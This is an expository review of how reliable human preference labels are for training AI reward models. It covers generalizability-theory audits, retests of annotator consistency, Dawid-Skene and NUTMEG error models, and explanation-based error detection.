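A single "no preference" button still combines people who find the responses equally good with people who can't compare them, perhaps because they lack the expertise. Saravanan and colleagues show that giving each answer its own button recovers the share of each.

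This assumes that people use the buttons honestly. Someone may press "tie" to avoid reading two long responses, and someone with a slight preference may report it only when forced to choose. Including a few pairs of identical responses, as the similarity study did, checks whether annotators are paying attention, but it doesn't show how large a difference they require before they pick a winner.

### Crossed designs and generalizability theory

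Repeat labels show the persistent disagreement on a single comparison. A crossed design, in which every annotator judges every item, shows which parts of that disagreement extend across items. Researchers usually analyze such data with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational testing. It treats a score as a sum of effects and estimates how much variance each contributes.

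*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the theory to its traditional subject, graded writing. The main effects are differences in test-takers' writing ability, task difficulty, and rater strictness. These can also interact, as when a test-taker does unusually well on one task or a rater is unusually strict with one person. The residual combines the three-way interaction with noise.

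For preference data, the average τ over a set of comparisons is the sum of the annotator effect, such as a general taste for longer responses, and the interaction between annotator and comparison, which covers opinions about particular pairs. If each annotator judges each comparison only once, the interaction can't be told apart from wavering, because both appear as a single unexpected label. The annotator effect alone therefore gives a lower bound on the average τ.

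Repetition separates the interaction from the noise. *Machine individuality* (2026) shows this with language models that rated words several times. Its equation for a rating of word i by model j on occasion k is

rating = overall average + word i + model j + (word i × model j) + noise on occasion k

When a model labels the same word repeatedly, any unusual judgment it has of that word persists, while noise averages out. The same equation would work for comparisons and for human annotators.

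*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method: repetitions are interchangeable, the effects add up with no interactions beyond two-way ones, and the random effects are independent and average to zero. Memory violates the first assumption, since a remembered answer isn't interchangeable with a fresh one.

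### Eight systems, 290 sentences and three annotators

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, used generalizability theory to audit their own benchmark. Eight language models summarized the emotion in Bangla sentences with one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then rated every model's emojis for 290 sentences from 1 to 5, for a total of 6,960 ratings with none missing. The variance among these ratings, leaving out the differences between the eight systems, divides as follows:

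| Source | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 29.1% | Some people give higher ratings throughout |
| Sentence × annotator | 22.9% | People differ in how they rate the emojis for a particular sentence |
| Sentence | 7.3% | Some sentences get higher ratings from everyone |
| Interactions with the system | about 8% | A system does better with some sentences or some people |
| Residual | 32.6% | Everything else, including within-person variation |

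The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Annotators accounted for 22.1% of the total sum of squares, and systems for 0.7%.

The average scores of the eight systems ranged from 3.325 to 3.667. An F test checks whether a spread like this is larger than chance would produce, and the result depends on what counts as chance. The mean square for systems, which measures how far apart their averages are, was 11.85. Dividing it by the residual mean square of 0.64 gives F = 18.62, a value that equally good systems would practically never produce. Dividing it instead by the mean square for the interaction between system and annotator, which was 20.25, gives F = 0.59, and equally good systems would produce a value at least that high 76% of the time.

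The two tests serve different purposes. Suppose one annotator rates system X one point above system Y, and another rates Y 0.9 points above X. Their average favors X by 0.05 points. With enough sentences, that small lead becomes statistically significant when compared with the residual variance, which is the right comparison if the only goal is to please these two people. But the lead gives almost no information about what a third person would prefer. Predicting that requires comparing the lead with how much the difference between systems varies from person to person.

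Sadab and Sakhawat found the same reversal when they compared systems in pairs. Of the 28 differences, 19 were significant in a conventional test over sentences, but none were significant in a test that treated each annotator as one observation. All three annotators favored the same system in only 5 of the 28 pairs. Dropping one annotator changed the winner in two of the three cases. Claude-3-Haiku came first without one annotator and last without another.

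A similar mistake can affect claims about groups of annotators. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyzed a dataset of 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness by 262 people, each of whom rated many comments. Earlier work on the dataset had reported effects of gender and age, but once the analysis gave each person their own baseline, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the personal baselines may explain the change, but their method also pushes small effects toward zero. Hateful words still changed older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

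### Why more sentences don't make three annotators reliable

Generalizability theory can also predict how reliable a different design would be. For a ranking of systems, Sadab and Sakhawat use the coefficient

G = V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × annotator)/a + V(system × sentence)/s + V(residual)/(a·s)]

where V is a variance component, a is the number of annotators and s is the number of sentences. G runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a common threshold for a reliable ranking. The annotator effect, the largest of the components with a known cause, is absent because every annotator rated every system. A strict annotator lowers all eight scores equally.

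The mean squares imply that V(system × annotator) is about 0.068, or 3.5% of the variance in the table. Although small, this component limits the benchmark's reliability because adding sentences does not reduce it. With three annotators and 290 sentences, it contributes 0.0225 to the denominator of G, while the two terms that shrink with more sentences contribute about 0.001 together. G is 0.336 and would reach only about 0.35 with unlimited sentences.

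Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a G of 0.8 would take 27 annotators, and a G of 0.9 would take 70. These numbers are optimistic because they treat the variance of the eight observed averages, about 0.012, as the true variance between systems, when part of it comes from the annotators' disagreement about the systems. Subtracting this part in the standard way gives a slightly negative number, so the data are compatible with no difference in average appeal among the eight systems. In that case, no panel could rank them reliably.

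Likewise, training a reward model on more comparisons from the same three people improves its estimate of what those three like on average, not of what the population likes.

The number of emojis, a recorded feature of each output, explains some of the annotators' disagreement about systems. One annotator's ratings rose by 0.329 points for each additional emoji, another's rose by 0.085, and the third's fell by 0.024. The systems' averages ranged from 2.6 to nearly 5 emojis per sentence, so the first annotator's preference for emojis alone could separate two systems' average ratings by more than three-quarters of a point. A model given the annotator's identity and the number of emojis could predict this part of the disagreement. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with equal numbers of emojis, Gemini-2.0-Flash moved from sixth place to first.

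### How far the result generalizes

The audit shows that this benchmark can't rank these systems, but the audit is weak evidence about how much people disagree in general, because three annotators are too few to estimate the variance between people. If annotators' leniency follows a normal distribution, a 95% interval for its variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. All three annotators were also university-educated and of similar age. Sadab and Sakhawat acknowledge that a broader panel could show less variance, and that they haven't demonstrated the same failures on other benchmarks.

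How much raters agree depends heavily on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated model responses, and the correlation between two raters averaged 0.967. It was about 0.17 in the emoji study, where raters judged how well three or four emojis capture a sentence, a task that leaves unusual room for taste.

The format also matters because an annotator who gives everything high scores adds variance to ratings but not to choices between two responses. Anand compared the formats using language models as judges. On questions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, a single judge giving scores could reach a G of at most 0.60, however many questions were used, or 0.80 if the panel included only current models. When judges chose between two responses, the limit rose to 0.986. But choosing introduced a new error, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more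 often when its response came first.

People can still differ widely when choosing between two responses. The data in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) are much closer to ordinary preference data than those in the emoji study. Seven English and psychology students each read 60 pairs of short stories by language models and had to choose one from each pair, with no ties allowed. One story in each pair came from a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, and the other from a model without that training. Two students agreed on the better story 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. One student chose the reasoning model's story in 36.7% of pairs and another in 80%, a wider range than chance would produce with 60 choices each.

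The analysis covered 18 combinations of three model pairings and six questions about each pair of stories. In 12 of them, the variance between students was larger than the variance between story pairs. As in the emoji study, the choice of error term changed the conclusions. One model was clearly ahead in 10 of the 18 combinations when the analysis allowed only for variation between story pairs, but in only five when it also allowed for variation between students. At its higher reasoning setting, GPT-5 won 62.9% of the overall choices against GPT-4o, but the 95% interval that allows for both kinds of variation runs from 45.7% to 80.8%.

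These stories were also deliberately hard to separate by quality. In an earlier study with the same rating criteria and a wider range of story quality, single-reader reliability averaged 0.24, compared with 0.08 here. A dataset that pairs good responses with bad ones will have a larger share of variance between comparisons and a smaller share between people.

Students account for roughly 10% of the variance and story pairs for roughly 7%. The typical components were 0.38 for students and 0.28 for pairs, on a scale where the randomness of a single choice contributes about 3.29. The remaining 83% includes both firm opinions about particular stories and choices that students might have made differently on another day.

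The study attributes the disagreement to differences in taste, mainly because most students' overall choices matched their own answers about specific qualities, such as empathy or engagement. But the students gave all their answers about a pair in the same sitting, so a passing impression could have influenced every answer. With a disagreement rate of 48.1%, τ could average as much as 0.96 if no student would ever reverse a choice. The students' general leanings toward one type of model guarantee only that it averages at least about 0.1. A second round of labels from the same seven students would narrow that range.

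## How stable one person's answers are

Having the same person label an item more than once can separate lasting disagreement between people from one person's wavering, but few preference datasets include such repeat labels. Survey respondents can waver too. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave months later. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, producing what survey researchers call non-attitudes.

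The psychologist Paul Slovic described a related problem in 1995. People often have no ready-made ranking of their options, so they construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. As a result, someone may choose A over B and still give B the higher score on a numerical scale. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference reflects something the person cares about, but it may change when the question is reworded.

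In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference data contain both, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine labels.

### Similar prompts with different ratings

To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which the same person rated nearly the same thing more than once. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,396 people around the world talked to language models about topics of their choice. They rated the responses with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

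The researchers measured how similar two prompts were using a sentence-embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They kept pairs that the same person had rated, with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no prompt appears twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

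Both rates include differences that aren't contradictions. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the annotator gave the higher rating, by more than 15 points, to the prompt that the researchers judged more harmful, as a consistent annotator might.

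Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the participant may have reacted to a difference between the responses. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold found that 54.9% of a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. PRISM shows up to four responses to an opening prompt, so this pool probably contains many pairs of different responses to the same prompt, where a 15-point gap is an ordinary preference.

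### Forty-four identical repeats

The cleanest PRISM cases had the same participant, prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 of these with ratings at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
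| Measurement artifact, such as confusion or carelessness | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that a person who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 |

These counts can't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers chose the 44 cases because the ratings differed, and the paper gives no count of identical repeats that received similar ratings. If there were thousands of such repeats, non-attitudes would be a minor problem.

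The coding rules also contributed to the result. The coders asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and treated a "no" as evidence of a non-attitude. The rules nearly guaranteed that greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges would be coded as non-attitudes, and all 18 were. Some careless ratings were probably coded that way too. One participant rated an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 one time and 15 another, and the coders called this a non-attitude. They blamed confusion or inattention when a participant rated a useless response highly, but a low rating for a good response can be just as careless.

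Some of the 44 cases may be pairs of ratings given at the same time, although the paper describes them as ratings from different occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same text twice. In one case, the response is to a user thanking the model for its advice, which fits the middle of a conversation. If the participant rated both copies at once, the difference in scores might come from carelessness or from assuming that the two must differ, but not from a change of mind.

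Ratings can also change when preferences don't. An annotator in a bad mood might mark everything down by 20 points and still choose the same response in every comparison.

### The same request in different words

The researchers judged that the prompts in each of the other three PluriHarms pairs were the same request in different words. Across the 281 observations on these pairs, the gap between the two ratings was at most 15 points in 70.8%, 16 to 30 in 12.5%, and more than 30 in 16.7%. The gap was above 30 in 5% of cases for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22.2% for two about finding security flaws in an app, and 24.2% for two about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0.

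Answers to the two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the change in wording shifted people's answers in a common direction. A model can learn this kind of effect because the wording is part of its input, though a developer may not want it to. Answers to the two security prompts averaged 48.2 and 49.3, so individual shifts on that pair largely canceled out.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat the large gaps as constructed preferences, but nobody rated the same wording twice, so ordinary wavering could have produced some of the gaps. The two reactor prompts also may not be equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. An annotator could reasonably see the first as sabotage and the second as reckless operation. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and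 Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

### What happens when the less consistent half is removed

In the PluriHarms dataset, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The dataset has no repeated prompts, so the researchers measured consistency indirectly. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, the researchers divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings. They treated a lower ratio as a sign of more stable preferences.

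The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average rating was −0.65. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% figure appears to combine the two (28 of 150), but a developer would apply only one of these filters. The abstract also presents the 13.2 points as the effect of filtering, but that is the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

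Removing any 50 people would flip some labels, especially in this dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately drew 64% of the prompts from the middle of the harm range. The paper doesn't report how many labels flip when a random half of the people are removed.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency. Li and colleagues generated prompts at eleven levels of harm, so prompts on one theme can range from mild to severe. An annotator who rates a mild privacy prompt 10 and a serious one 90 has a higher variance within the theme than someone who rates every privacy prompt 80. Annotators therefore score as less consistent for noticing differences that Li and colleagues deliberately included.

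Strict annotators can look more consistent because the scale stops at 100. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts on a severe theme 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100, and rates five prompts on other themes 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The ratio for the severe theme is 0.53. A stricter annotator sees the same differences but adds 30 points to every rating, up to the maximum. Three of the severe prompts now score 100, and the ratio falls to 0.27. The stricter annotator looks about twice as consistent, although both applied their standards equally consistently. Dividing by each annotator's own variance doesn't remove this effect. Lenient annotators can likewise look more consistent on mild themes, where their ratings bunch up near zero, so the net effect depends on the mix of prompts. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the −0.65 correlation comes from the limits of the scale.

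Even with a better measure, the filter might remove a real minority view. The less consistent half is also more permissive, and some permissiveness is systematic. Li and colleagues found that male, liberal and more educated annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, although all the annotator traits in that analysis together explained only about 2% of the variance. A developer could ask the permissive annotators to rate the same prompts again. If they gave the same low ratings, excluding them would be a choice about whose values count rather than a correction for noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators this way produces better reward models.

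### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain annotators' inconsistencies, because these persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and they vary with wording and content. Someone who passes a check can still lapse ten items later, so the comparison of prompt pairs is stronger evidence. Both Goldman Sachs prompts averaged 6.2, so a random click on one would usually land more than 30 points from an honest rating of the other. Gaps that large appeared in only 5% of cases, compared with 24.2% for the reactor prompts, and random clicking can't explain most of that difference.

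Another objection is that better statistical models could absorb the inconsistency, for example by giving each annotator a separate error rate. The researchers accept that this is often reasonable, since a model can treat choosing A 75% of the time as a weak preference for A. But they argue that a single error rate would hide the different causes of inconsistency, which need different responses. Developers should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences on the spot, and fix the interface where it confuses people.

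The paper also argues that standard noise models can't handle inconsistency that leans toward permissive ratings. This is less convincing, since a model can give each annotator a personal baseline. The argument about different responses is better, but it requires data that can distinguish the causes of inconsistency. The paper concedes that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical ratings, though a tie option would help distinguish them.

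### Retests on other tasks

Direct evidence from repeated labels is scarce. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language technology research, reported whether annotators gave the same answers when they labeled the same items again.

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is the closest match to ordinary preference data. Participants preferred the same response again in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons that difference could be chance. Their answers varied even though they were judging responses to their own earlier queries and didn't have to guess what an unknown user wanted. The scale had a middle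 option, so some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other response.

A model can be more than 68% accurate even if people repeat their own answers only 68% of the time, just as its accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Setting ties aside, if everyone makes their usual choice 80% of the time, two answers from the same person match 68% of the time, but a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would be right 80% of the time.

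People can label more consistently when a task has clearer answers. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person assigned topics to news articles twice, and the two sets of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Stability can also differ between two parts of one task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The changes followed a pattern in two of the myths, where the expert often started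 the same function one step earlier or later than before. The evidence comes from one person, who had also designed the labels, but it shows that a single consistency score for an annotator can hide differences between parts of a task.

Some of this instability may be predictable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave people the same medical triage choices in ten sessions over two weeks. How stable their answers were was related to their response times and, more clearly, to how difficult they found the choice. Developers could record how difficult people find each choice and use this to predict which labels are likely to change.

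*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a design that can help distinguish wavering from a change of mind. It asked 1,410 people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in five sessions up to three days apart. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. Someone who answers the same choice differently within a session is probably wavering or not reading carefully. If their answers match within each session but change between sessions, they have more likely changed their mind, although the answers within a session may match because the person remembered the first one.

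### Annotators who learn

Annotators may also change their answers because they get better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people identified which of 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, appeared in written dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts), compared with about 0.32 between different people.

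On average, annotators kept 65% of their labels for each technique. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but "liking" became 25% less common and "labeling" became 46% more common. The most common switch was from "liking" to "labeling". Random changes would mostly cancel out, so these shifts suggest that people changed how they applied the categories.

Showing that the new labels were better is harder, because the task has no answer key. A language model was given 30 labeled examples and then labeled a separate set of test dialogues. Its answers matched the annotators' labels slightly better when the examples came from the final round than when they came from the first (0.536 against 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match). But the same annotators had labeled the test dialogues after the first round and after a question-and-answer session about the task. The final-round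 examples may have worked better because they matched habits the annotators had formed by then.

Markiewicz and colleagues point out that perfect self-agreement would mean annotators had learned nothing. A developer who removes annotators for changing their answers may therefore remove those who improved. An interviewee in *Data Annotation as Measurement* said that as people code data, their "understanding of the construct will change".

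A third round of labels would help show whether annotators change their answers at random or because they are learning. If the changes are random, every pair of rounds should agree equally often. If annotators learn early on and then settle, the last two rounds should agree with each other more than either agrees with the first. If developers also record when each label was made, they could train a model on the shift and use it to predict what experienced annotators would choose.

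Retesting can also make tired annotators careless and lower their standards, according to the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, whose warning is cited in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020). In the social influence study, annotators took 5.9 minutes per dialogue in the final round, down from 6.6, and reported a heavier workload. They may have become more skilled, more tired or both.

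### Consistent answers to different questions

An annotator who gives the same answer every time may still be interpreting the question differently from other annotators. When comparing two explanations of compound interest, one annotator might always judge which is easier for a beginner, while another judges which is more complete. An analysis of repeat labels would classify their disagreement as entirely persistent.

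Something like this may have happened in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where annotators closely matched their own earlier ratings. Different annotators agreed fairly well about whether two responses were similar in form (alpha of 0.61), but less about whether they were similar in meaning (alpha of 0.33). They may have had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, or they may have shared one idea and applied it differently, and their consistency with their own earlier ratings fits both explanations.

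Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that none of their consistency tests can detect when annotators interpret a question differently. They suggest interviewing annotators about how they reached their judgments and testing statistically whether an item works differently across groups. If annotators disagree because they interpret the question differently, the developer should fix the question before training a model to give different users different answers.

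## Telling mistakes from valid differences

A preference label is a mistake if the annotator would change it after noticing something they had missed, such as an arithmetic error in one response or a line in the instructions. If they would still keep the label, their disagreement with other annotators is a valid difference. Having the same annotator label the comparison again can't separate the two, because they can make the same mistake twice.

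The oldest method for finding mistakes uses only the pattern of agreement among annotators. Later methods also use information about the annotators or the reasons they give.

### Grading annotators without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were working with patient records, where observers can make errors and the true answer may be unavailable. Their method estimates each observer's error rates anyway. Applied to comparisons, it assumes that one response is the correct choice and proceeds as follows:

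1. Guess the correct answers, usually from the votes. If three of five annotators choose A, start with a 60% chance that A is correct.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates as if the guesses were right. Among comparisons where A is probably correct, how often did this annotator choose A? Each comparison counts in proportion to its probability. Do the same for B.
3. Re-estimate the correct answers, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
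4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a formula that for two responses becomes

P(A correct, given the labels) ∝ P(A correct) × the product, over annotators, of P(this annotator's label if A is correct)

The same calculation for B gives a second number, and dividing each by their sum turns them into probabilities.

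We can estimate each annotator's accuracy without an answer key from how often the annotators agree. Suppose three annotators are correct 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and make their errors independently. The first and second then agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. Reversing the rescaling gives (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90%, the first annotator's accuracy. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three informative annotators are also enough when people err more often in one direction, as long as their answers are independent once the correct answer is fixed.

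The assumption of one correct answer suits the examples in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, where anaesthetists rate patients' health and dentists assess teeth. Dawid-Skene works well when that assumption holds. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 1,500 items with known answers and 12 annotators, of whom five were experts, five mediocre and two usually wrong. With three to seven votes per item, Dawid-Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote.

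### How a consistent minority comes to look incompetent

Comparisons in preference data may have no single correct answer. Suppose five annotators judge ten comparisons. In six, one response contains an obvious error, and everyone picks the other. The remaining four, like the compound-interest comparison, offer a short answer and a detailed one. Three annotators always choose the short answer, and two always choose the detailed one. Nobody makes a mistake, and annotators prefer response A as often as response B overall.

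In the first round, the method gives the short answer a 60% chance of being correct in each of the four split comparisons. It therefore estimates an accuracy of 84% for each majority annotator and 76% for each minority annotator. Step 3 then multiplies the chances of the labels in a split comparison. If the short answer is correct, three people were right and two were wrong, which has a probability of 0.84³ × 0.24² = 0.0341. If the detailed answer is correct, the probability is 0.16³ × 0.76² = 0.0024. The chance that the short answer is correct rises to about 93.5%, and the next rounds settle the matter:

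| Round | Chance that "short" is correct | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 97.4% | 62.6% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 100% | 60% |

Dawid-Skene gives the two people who like detail the same score as someone who shares the majority's taste but flips a coin on 80% of the comparisons. If the annotators judged everything again, the coin-flipper would reverse 48% of their choices and the two who like detail would reverse none, but Dawid-Skene doesn't use repeats. If the developer had hired three people who like detail and two who don't, the two who don't would have received the low score instead.

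*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this kind of model to preference labels. It estimates one "true preference" per comparison, scores each annotator's reliability, and drops predicted ties. The paper argues that estimating reliability and true preferences together keeps annotators from being penalized for judging ambiguous comparisons. In the example, this protects annotators for only one round. The method treats the split comparisons as ambiguous at first, but it soon assigns the majority choice a probability near 1 and counts every minority choice as an error.

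A related model, GLAD, also estimates how difficult each item is, so it can attribute some errors to hard comparisons. It still has to treat one side of every split as wrong.

If the two annotators in the minority each made independent errors on 40% of comparisons, they would agree with each other on 52% of them. They agree on all of them, which is too often for their supposed errors to be independent. They could share a taste or a misunderstanding.

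### A separate answer for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) replaces the single correct answer with one for each group of annotators. The model requires data on who gave each label and which group, such as an age bracket, each annotator belongs to.

In the model, an annotator who is paying attention always gives their group's answer. Otherwise they are "spamming", and their label follows a personal habit, such as usually choosing A. Spamming covers any careless or erroneous label. An annotator's competence is the share of the time they are not spamming. The model estimates the groups' answers and the annotators' competence together from the labels, using variational Bayes, a method for approximating the probabilities of unknowns. It starts by assuming that annotators are more likely to be mostly reliable or mostly unreliable than in between.

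In the example with five annotators, putting the annotators who prefer detail in their own group solves the problem. The two groups' answers match on six comparisons and differ on four, and every annotator is fully competent.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, who labeled 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups disagreed, from never to always, and how often annotators spammed, from 0% to 25% on average. As disagreement rose, Dawid-Skene and four other single-answer methods became less accurate about the minority's answers, while NUTMEG remained accurate for both groups. NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model with one answer per item.

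The simulated annotators behaved as the model assumes, with no differences of opinion within a group, so the test shows that the estimation works but not that real people fit the model. Small groups are also a problem because, with five randomly chosen annotators per item, about a third of the items have no label from a group that makes up 20% of annotators. NUTMEG can fill the gap using other items on which the observed groups gave the same answers, but this is a guess based on the missing group's usual behavior.

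A second simulation set spam at 10% and had the groups disagree on 20% of items. NUTMEG needed five labels per item to recover a group's answers with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of the annotators, and more than 15 when it made up 10%. Always giving the minority the majority's correct answer would already have been 80% accurate, so NUTMEG eliminated a little over half of the remaining errors.

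Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that also records annotators' demographics. They trained classifiers on NUTMEG's labels, with a separate output for each group, and tested how closely the classifiers predicted the spread of labels from new annotators in each group. These classifiers did better on politeness than ones trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or every annotator's raw labels, but there was no significant difference on offensiveness. The experiment didn't include a plain majority vote within each group, so it can't show how much of the politeness gain came from detecting spam and how much from giving each group its own answer.

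Ivey and colleagues attribute the offensiveness result to disagreement that didn't correspond to annotators' groups. For example, some people found an encouraging remark offensive if it contained vulgar language, and others didn't. NUTMEG can't represent such differences unless someone supplies the right groups. If men and women both split 60/40 over short and detailed answers, grouping annotators by gender repeats the original mistake within each group. Demographic groups may often fail in this way, since annotators' recorded traits explained very little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings.

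Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could instead group annotators by their past labels, though they haven't tested this. This would group together people who like detail, but it would also group together people who misread the instructions in the same way, and treat their mistaken labels as correct for that group.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) asked annotators why they chose each label and later asked them whether the reason still made sense. The task was natural language inference, in which a person decides whether one statement makes a second one true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The 500 items came from a dataset of items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

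In the first round, four annotators gave each item one or more labels and explained each label in one sentence, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

Annotators upheld 1,712 of their own explanations (88.6%). At least two of the three other annotators upheld 1,601 of all the explanations (82.8%). Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error if no annotator upheld their own explanation for it. By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.5, so most of the disagreement remained.

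Some errors were plain slips. One annotator justified a label on a sentence about Jesuits in Asia by saying that "the speaker does not understand", which had nothing to do with the item, and all four annotators later rejected that reason. Other cases were less clear, such as an item where annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as five or six cents and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "contradiction" and later rejected their own reason. The definition counts this as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reason.

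Peers were sometimes stricter than authors, especially about "neutral" labels. Of the 153 neutral explanations that failed at least one of the two checks, 92 had their author's support but not their peers'. Whether those are mistakes depends on whose judgment counts. Relying on the author protects minority views but also keeps any misunderstanding the author still holds. If peers decide instead, the result is again a majority vote, but on explanations rather than labels.

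Annotators may also reject their own good reason after reading three others that support a different label. Anonymity reduces social pressure but doesn't stop people from treating consensus as evidence. Removing the labels that their own authors rejected raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, and removing those that peers rejected raised it to 0.69. The last rise is partly automatic, because deleting labels that other people reject makes the rest agree more.

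The researchers then tested whether automatic detectors could find the 129 errors by ranking all 878 labels from most to least suspicious:

| Ranking method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Chance | about 15 |
| Best method based on a classifier's behavior during training | about 24 |
| Fewest of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 35 |
| Fewest of the four annotators chose the label | 42 |
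| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 46 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 47 |

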